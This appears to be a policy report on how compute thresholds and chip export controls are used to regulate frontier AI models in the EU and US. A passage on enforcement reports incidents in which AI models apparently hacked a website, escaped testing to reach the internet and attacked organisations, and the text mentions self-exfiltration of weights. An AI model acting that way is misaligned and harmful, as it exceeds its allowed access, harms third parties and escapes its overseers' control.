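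The duty to protect physical infrastructure makes hardware legally relevant again, even though the model's provider often rents it. A company that trains on a cloud provider's chips presumably has to secure that protection through its contract. The Commission also treats serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control.

Providers of smaller models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the documentation rules, but providers in the upper tier must meet all their duties even if they publish the weights.

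The company that owes the duties may not have trained the model. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a developer clearly rules out distribution in the EU but another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the Commission regards the second company as the provider. That company could face duties based on the compute used in a training run whose details it may not know.

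A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Providers that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so few companies are likely to ignore them.

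### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that other companies trained. The AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. The Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute.

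A third of the compute used to train the model on 10,000 chips is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or another 30 days on the same machines. If the modifier doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the upper-tier duties for its version and must notify the Commission. Its ordinary documentation and copyright duties cover only its own changes.

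The Commission chose a proportion because fine-tuning on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A proportion is reasonable for comparing modifications of different models, but gives an odd result for the largest ones. For the model trained on 100,000 chips, the indicative mark is about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier could use eight times the compute that creates the presumption for a new model and still be below the mark. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the mark and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

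SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed compute threshold for modified models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a separate covered model. A fixed threshold is easier to check because the modifier only needs to know how much compute it used itself. California's current law, SB 53, has no such threshold and counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications. This leaves some doubt about whether a company that makes a small change to another developer's very large model takes on a developer's duties.

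### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission, through its AI Office, can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and take a model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

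The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The second set concerned duties that apply to every general-purpose model, whether or not its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP.

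In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents they had disclosed over the summer. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

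Such a case would test how early a developer's duties begin. The AI Act exempts research activities, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's view that a model's life begins with the main training run, well before release, supports their reading. The companies could answer that most of the Act's duties fall on providers, and that a company becomes a model's provider only when it places the model on the market.

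The published accounts describe no dispute over whether a model had passed 10^25. The Commission would find such a dispute difficult because it relies on the providers for the figures. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, criticises the fact that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. It calls on the EU to develop ways to verify these declarations, including those about compute. Cloud companies could check the figures against their rental records, but the AI Act does not require them to report their customers' totals.

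### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in Europe, the duties can begin before training ends, because the law covers developers that have started a run and intend to use that much compute. It then separates developers by size. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, sets out what each group must do:

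- All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, with its intended uses and restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and must not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.
- Large frontier developers, whose gross revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must review it every year and send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of their models every three months.

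A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escaping human control.

The revenue condition spares small companies the most expensive duties, but it depends on sales, not spending. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, training on 100,000 chips for 90 days (216 million chip-hours) would cost $432 million. A start-up could raise that from investors before selling anything. It would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but would not have to write a safety framework.

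SB 53 sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations. A developer can't avoid the law's duties by showing that its model is mediocre, and officials can't extend them to an exceptional model trained with less compute. This gives companies more certainty than the EU's system and regulators less discretion. A state agency reviews the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

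The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. A distilled model is now covered only if its own total compute is high enough.

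Maldonado reports that Illinois SB 315 uses the same definition, so the three states now have nearly the same threshold. The duties they impose on developers differ more. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and that only Illinois requires an outside body to evaluate their models. California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

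CSIS also notes that SB 1047 would have imposed duties on cloud companies as well as developers, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer laws dropped both requirements. As a result, none of the three state laws regulates the owners of the hardware, although each depends on a measure of the computation done on it.

### The revoked executive order and the bills in Congress

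The 10^26 figure came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. No known model had passed that threshold at the time, and it was meant to cover future systems. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because a much smaller model could be dangerous in that field.

The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industries important to national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report regularly on their training plans, the results of safety tests and the measures they had taken in response. Because the duties rested on a presidential order, President Trump could end them without Congress. He revoked the order with Executive Order 14148 in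 January 2025, before the Bureau had made the rule final.

Since then, the Trump administration has opposed most state regulation. According to CSIS, a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the administration recommended that Congress override them. In June 2026 it also created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

Maldonado reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, uses the same 10^26 definition as the states. If Congress adopted it, the figure from Biden's order would return with a firmer legal basis than the order gave it. The draft was not law in early December 2026, and neither were the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, three other proposals to regulate developers of the most advanced models.

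### Training compute as evidence of negligence

A court could also consider training compute even if no statute mentions it. Pistillo and colleagues make this argument mainly about negligence, the area of law that requires people who carelessly cause harm to compensate the victim. In American law, the victim generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm affects both the existence of a duty and the link between the carelessness and the injury.

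The argument starts from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. Models make fewer errors as developers increase compute, data and the number of weights together, and developers plan their spending around this. A company that trained a model with 10^26 operations therefore had reason to expect that the model would be powerful and that some people would misuse it or try to steal it. If the company released the model after little testing, or protected the weights poorly, a victim could argue that the harm was foreseeable. In Hohfeld's terms, training compute would again be an evidential fact, and a judge or jury could decide how much weight it deserved.

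Training compute probably deserves only modest weight as evidence of what a developer should have foreseen. A court cannot tell from the fact that a model took 10^26 operations to train whether the developer should have expected it to help with a cyberattack or to encourage a teenager to harm himself. Pistillo and colleagues say that practical abilities follow compute less smoothly than error rates do. The developer's own test results would be much better evidence, and in a lawsuit the victim can usually demand to see them. Compute would be most useful against a developer that ran no tests, as a reason why a careful company would have run them.

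Some companies have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards for more capable models. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that such a commitment might create a duty of care, and that a court might use training compute to help decide what the duty required. If the company broke its promise, evidence of training compute could also support a false advertising claim.

The statutory thresholds might also help a victim. A company that has notified the Commission has stated in writing that its model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so it can hardly deny later that it knew this. But the presumption that follows from the figure exists for the purposes of the AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so a court would have to decide for itself what the figure proved.

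No court appears to have used training compute as the trigger for a developer's duties. Pistillo and colleagues say judges might do so. The claims against Character Technologies concerned the design of its app.

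## How well training compute identifies the models regulators have in mind

The compute thresholds in Europe and the American states rely on the assumptions that a model trained with more compute will be more capable and that a more capable model can do more harm. The first assumption was fairly reliable while developers improved their models mainly by making training runs bigger. By early 2026, however, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP scored about as well on standard tests as one trained with more than eighty times as much.

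### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are curves that relate a model's error at predicting the next token to the compute used to train it. The error falls smoothly, by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP improves prediction about as much as going from 10^24 to 10^25, at ten times the cost. A developer can train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how a much larger one will perform before paying for it.

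Meta's Llama 3 models are a good test of how training compute affects performance, because the company released eight of them within eight months in 2024 and its methods probably changed little in that time. They ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to their benchmark scores and used it to predict those of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, assuming it had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. The assumption is uncertain, since Epoch AI's estimate is only about three times, but more compute clearly went with higher scores. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training with more compute, power and data has consistently improved performance.

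Scaling laws apply when everything except scale stays the same. A compute threshold in a statute covers models from different companies and different years, which may have little in common. Scaling laws also predict average error, not whether a model will be able to find a software vulnerability or plan the synthesis of a toxin.

Capability predicts risk even less reliably than compute predicts capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published a few months before SB 53 became law, objects that training compute does not reflect how developers distribute a model or how people use it. A model's training compute is the same whether its developer offers it only through a monitored service or publishes its weights for anyone to modify.

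### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and lists training compute estimates where it has them. In some cases, a model's capability is far from what its training compute would suggest.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
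| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

GPT-4 is above the EU threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and is below the threshold, although it scores 22 points higher. Of the five models, only Grok 4 is above the American threshold, and it is not the best of them. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that xAI, which developed Grok 4, lacked the algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made.

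Epoch AI regards its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but an eighty-fold gap is too large for estimation error to explain. More importantly, the list has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 158 and 156 in spring 2026. If these took far more compute than Kimi K2.5, training compute still helps identify the very best models, even though it misses strong models a few months behind them.

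### Better methods and data

The main reason for the divergence is that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Researchers express this as

*effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute*

If better methods and data make training ten times as efficient, 10^25 FLOP achieves what 10^26 did before. The statutory thresholds are based only on the number of operations, so models trained at the same threshold become more capable every year.

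Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a gain of two to six times a year. A February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of ten times, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between two and fifty. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, fits a line for each level, and combines the slopes. Weighting the levels by judgement gives 60 times a year, and taking the median slope gives 16.

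| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a capability that took 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 16 or 60 times | 10 or 7 months |

These figures are all imprecise. Developers often keep training compute secret, benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful, and some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. The Epoch AI essay mentions one such line that implied a gain of 30,000 times a year, and its author accepts that an earlier estimate of his own may have been far too high. But even at the slowest rate in the table, within three and a half years a fixed threshold misses capabilities it once covered.

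*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that improve efficiency more at larger scale. One was the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If most gains are like this, developers with little compute benefit least from them and scale remains important, which supports the threshold. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion relies on extrapolating the results to 10^23. The analysis also leaves out better training data, which the Epoch AI essay describes as a major source of recent gains.

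### Learning from a larger model

A small developer can also train its model on answers from a much larger model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, and for smaller models trained on its outputs. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 71.5 percent correctly, while a smaller version with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8 percent.

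This training needs very little compute. About four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to a smaller model. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training the 32-billion-weight version on that many tokens would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. The compute that produced the smaller model's starting weights also counts toward the threshold, but under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 does not.

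How much the smaller model gains depends on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model with three billion weights on the worked answers of three commercial models. Its score on school maths problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, compared with only 3 percent after training on bare questions and answers. On harder competition problems, it scored between 12 and 16 percent after training on worked answers and 11 percent after training on bare questions and answers.

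In an essay on distillation, Epoch AI guesses that the method can cut the compute companies need severalfold across a broad range of abilities, and by far more for narrow ones. It adds that distilled models can do well on the benchmarks they trained for and worse elsewhere. A developer that uses only distillation also trails whoever built the larger model. A threshold that covers the leaders therefore still applies to the companies that reach a new capability first, but it may not apply to those that spread it afterwards.

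### Compute after pre-training

Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training (learning to predict text) as for everything that followed. In late 2024 they found ways to train models to reason through problems, which made extra compute at that later stage unusually productive. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training would need $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5, which beat the larger GPT-4.5 on many tasks.

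The EU counts compute used after pre-training toward a model's total. But one FLOP at this later stage may add more capability than one in pre-training, and both count equally under the law. Epoch AI expected this problem to fade, because compute for later training was growing about tenfold every four months and would soon make up a large share of the total.

The law does not count the compute used for inference. A reasoning model does better on hard problems if it can work on them for longer, and the user decides how much compute to spend on that. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It also lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: using unusually large amounts of inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

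Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Adding inference compute to the legal total would not solve the problem, because the amount varies by user and nobody knows it when the model is released.

### Small models with dangerous specialities

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a pathogen even if it cannot hold a conversation. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large models the bill covered. Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's upper tier would not automatically cover a biology model above that level, because the tier applies only to general-purpose models.

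Lawmakers have sometimes set a lower threshold for biology. Biden's revoked order used 10^23 operations. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a US Treasury rule that prohibits certain investments in Chinese companies involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if their data are primarily biological sequences. A lower threshold is a reasonable solution for a danger that regulators already recognise, but it requires them to know in advance which kinds of data are dangerous. A developer that mixes DNA with ordinary text may also be able to dispute whether its data are "primarily" biological.

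### How many models the thresholds cover

Maldonado, who wants lawmakers to replace the compute definition, wrote in August 2026 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The figures are quoted accurately, but they come from a projection published in May 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives central estimates of 10 models by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its estimates range from 10 to 80 models by 2027 and from 61 to 528 by 2030, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them build large models.

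The count covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or were the best of their time. It treats all versions built on one large training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one. Regulators that treat each version separately would have more models to supervise.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Of the 33, only Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

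Model counts may overstate the burden, because the duties fall on developers and one company can release many models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year. That is true of the largest runs but will not stay true of runs at 10^26, which Epoch AI expects to be average for a notable model by 2030. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would delay the growth in covered models by about a year, and Epoch AI still projects more than 100 models above that level by 2030.

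### Which way a threshold should move

Critics and supporters of compute thresholds both say that lawmakers should update them, but not always in the same direction. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models, as in the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, has to rise with the training compute that leading developers use, which has recently grown about fivefold a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26.

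If the aim is to cover every model that could help kill 50 people, the threshold has to fall over time, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a better one appears and developers need less compute each year to build an equally capable one. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain dangerous AI, says the effectiveness of such restraints depends on models below the threshold remaining harmless. California's definition of catastrophic risk fits this aim because it specifies an absolute amount of harm, but California uses the higher of the two thresholds. The law requires a state agency to review its definition by 1 January 2027, which will not be straightforward unless the agency first decides what the threshold is for.

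### The case for a first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Pistillo and colleagues treat a threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, not as a measure of risk, and the California report takes much the same view. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Compute is also an objective measure. Thresholds also exempt nearly everyone. At $2 per chip-hour and 35 percent of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP on chips like the H100 costs about $16 million, well beyond most universities and start-ups. This protection shrinks over time because chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the same run would cost under $5 million in three years.

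The defence that a compute threshold is only a first filter works better for the mediocre models it includes than for the dangerous ones it misses. Later scrutiny can correct a mistaken inclusion, as when the EU lets providers rebut the presumption, but a model the filter excludes gets no later scrutiny. Doctors design screening tests to err towards false alarms for the same reason. A threshold that omits Kimi K2.5 while including GPT-4 errs in the wrong direction. The EU can correct this by designating individual models, but the states cannot.

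Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also raise the concern that developers might stop training just below the threshold and so release worse models. This seems plausible for a company close to the threshold, but less so for the leading developers, for whom the lost performance would matter far more than the saved paperwork.

### Capability tests

Regulators could instead test models directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. For the EU, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) devised a method that scores a model in several domains, such as logical reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. Maldonado proposes that Congress ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write and update a capability-based definition.

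A capability test would have placed Kimi K2.5 above GPT-4. But a developer can't know the result until it has at least partly trained the model, and perhaps not even then. Benchmark scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's score at 146 to 158 and Kimi K2.5's at 145 to 155. If a law set the threshold at 150, neither company could be sure whether its model was above it.

A fixed threshold for benchmark scores goes out of date as the benchmarks become too easy. If the threshold instead moves with the best models' scores, a company's duties depend on its competitors' results.

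Companies now tune models to score well on benchmarks, but a legal test would also give them a reason to score badly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests cannot be the main trigger for regulation because they miss unknown dangers, and proposes using them to decide where to set the compute threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize FLOP thresholds but also want a clear line, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them.

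### Revenue, spending and the company as a whole

Revenue is the easiest measure to check because companies already keep accounts, but it reflects sales rather than what a company's models can do. Research spending is more relevant. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the final training run of its main model became smaller. A spending threshold, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, would have captured the company's growth, which a threshold for each model would have missed.

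A spending test, however, would miss companies that reach similar capabilities later at lower cost. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, has about the same ECI score as GPT-5. Spending also needs a legal definition, because companies can divide research among affiliates or describe it as something else. The California report calls general thresholds for developers undesirable in current conditions. SB 53 avoids some of these problems by combining compute with revenue.

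### Who counts the operations

Developers count their own training operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check that the reported figures are accurate or that companies have disclosed every relevant training run.

Epoch AI calculates a model's training compute from the number of weights and training tokens, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, when the developer publishes these figures. It rates its estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. For many others, it infers compute from benchmark scores by comparing them with those of models whose compute it knows. In Epoch AI's tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would have wrongly put the model above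 the EU threshold, since the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. The method is also circular as a check on the law, because it infers compute from the capability that compute is supposed to indicate.

Records from data centres would be better evidence, but a company's total chip use is little help in working out the compute behind any one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 35 percent of peak speed, that could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the Commission excludes failed and exploratory experiments when counting a model's training compute. An inspector would therefore need to know what each job was for, and probably only the developer's internal logs record that.

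A developer could also hide a run by splitting it among several sites. To counter such distributed training, *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each measure would extend supervision to more people who are doing nothing unusual, and a skilled adversary could evade the last. For the large companies that the laws mainly concern, auditing training logs against cloud invoices would be simpler.

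## The chip as a controlled export, and the attempt to reach model weights through it

An export control depends on a chip's speed, destination and buyer, which the seller usually knows before shipping, whereas a compute threshold depends on a total that only the developer can reliably calculate. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips on this basis since October 2022. In January 2025 it also tried to control the weights of models trained on those chips, probably the most direct attempt by any government so far to regulate models through hardware.

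The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The EAR list controlled items, each with a code such as 3A090. If the regulations require a licence for a listed item, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case.

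### Measuring the chip

Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain them. Some chips and computers also fall under other entries, for example because they encrypt data. Those entries have paragraphs ending in ".z" for items that meet the same performance thresholds.

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

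MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as an artificial neuron does with an input and a weight. The formula doubles the rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Its TPP is therefore

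2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the limit of 4,800 in the upper band, 3A090.a. Switching to 8-bit numbers barely changes a chip's TPP, because the bit length halves as the speed doubles, whereas the same switch can double a developer's total under the EU's rules. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts. The calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so it doesn't depend on how efficiently a customer will run the chip.

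A chip also falls into the upper band if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's parts that use the most advanced kinds of transistor. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches that density if this area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Without this limit, designers could sell smaller chips made with the same technology, and customers could buy more of them to make up the difference. A lower band, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. In December 2024 BIS also began controlling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

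Under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, an exporter can send an upper-band chip to China if it wasn't designed or marketed for data centres, such as a powerful gaming card. The exporter has to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead so that officials can review the sale.

### Destination, headquarters and foreign factories

The first controls, in October 2022, required a licence for exports to China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) divided 3A090 into the two bands and extended the requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

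The 2023 changes also added a test based on the buyer's headquarters. A company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it wants to use them, if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country. A destination test alone would let a Chinese cloud company put the same chips in a data centre in a country without controls, and BIS has cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In November 2026 BIS said that the test has always covered chips bought on such a company's behalf. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations.

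TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips in Taiwan, so a control that applied only to goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. BIS deals with this through foreign direct product rules, which bring a foreign-made item under US law because of how someone made it. The one for advanced chips, section 734.9(h), has two conditions:

- The item is a listed chip or computer, and either it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is. It is enough if a major component of the plant, such as an essential machine, is a product of that technology.
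- The supplier knows that the item is going to a destination the rule covers.

An H100 meets the first condition because chip factories depend on equipment made with American technology. The chip need not contain American parts or enter the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security added more rules of this type in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

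The export regulations make the manufacturer responsible for much of the checking. When it produces an advanced chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or authorised, the regulations presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a. The November 2026 rule left manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption. Designers based outside Taiwan and certain allied countries cannot become "authorized", which Holland & Knight notes affects companies in Israel.

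### H200 chips for China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse licences to export advanced data-centre chips to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, which matters most for inference, because a chip running a large model often spends more time reading weights from memory than calculating.

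Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence, and the applicant has to certify that it meets a series of conditions:

- *Volume.* The combined TPP of the chips it sends to China and Macau can be at most half of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States since its launch. If a company had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
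- *American supply.* The exports must not delay any orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for them.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory based in the United States must test the chips there before export. It can test a sample from each shipment, and it must not have a financial interest in the sale.
- *Customer checks.* The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes. The exporter has to describe how the buyer screens its own customers and protects the site, and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

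The new policy applies only to chips exported from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal for the same chips sent directly from a third country, or sold to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Oslo. The testing requirement partly explains these limits, since Taiwanese-made chips must first go to the United States for laboratory testing.

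The volume condition allows sales to China to grow in step with American sales, while the supply condition is meant to put American customers first. Neither limits how many chips any one Chinese developer can acquire. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its allocations

A year before the H200 decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to impose much broader controls through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which appeared a week before President Biden left office, required a licence to send chips in the upper band, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. It then divided countries into three tiers (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025).

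The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the EU. Companies based there could generally obtain chips without a licence after certifying that they would follow certain rules. The existing restrictions continued for Macau and the D:5 countries. BIS limited the total TPP of the chips that every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Brazil, could have.

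| Limit for the middle tier | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

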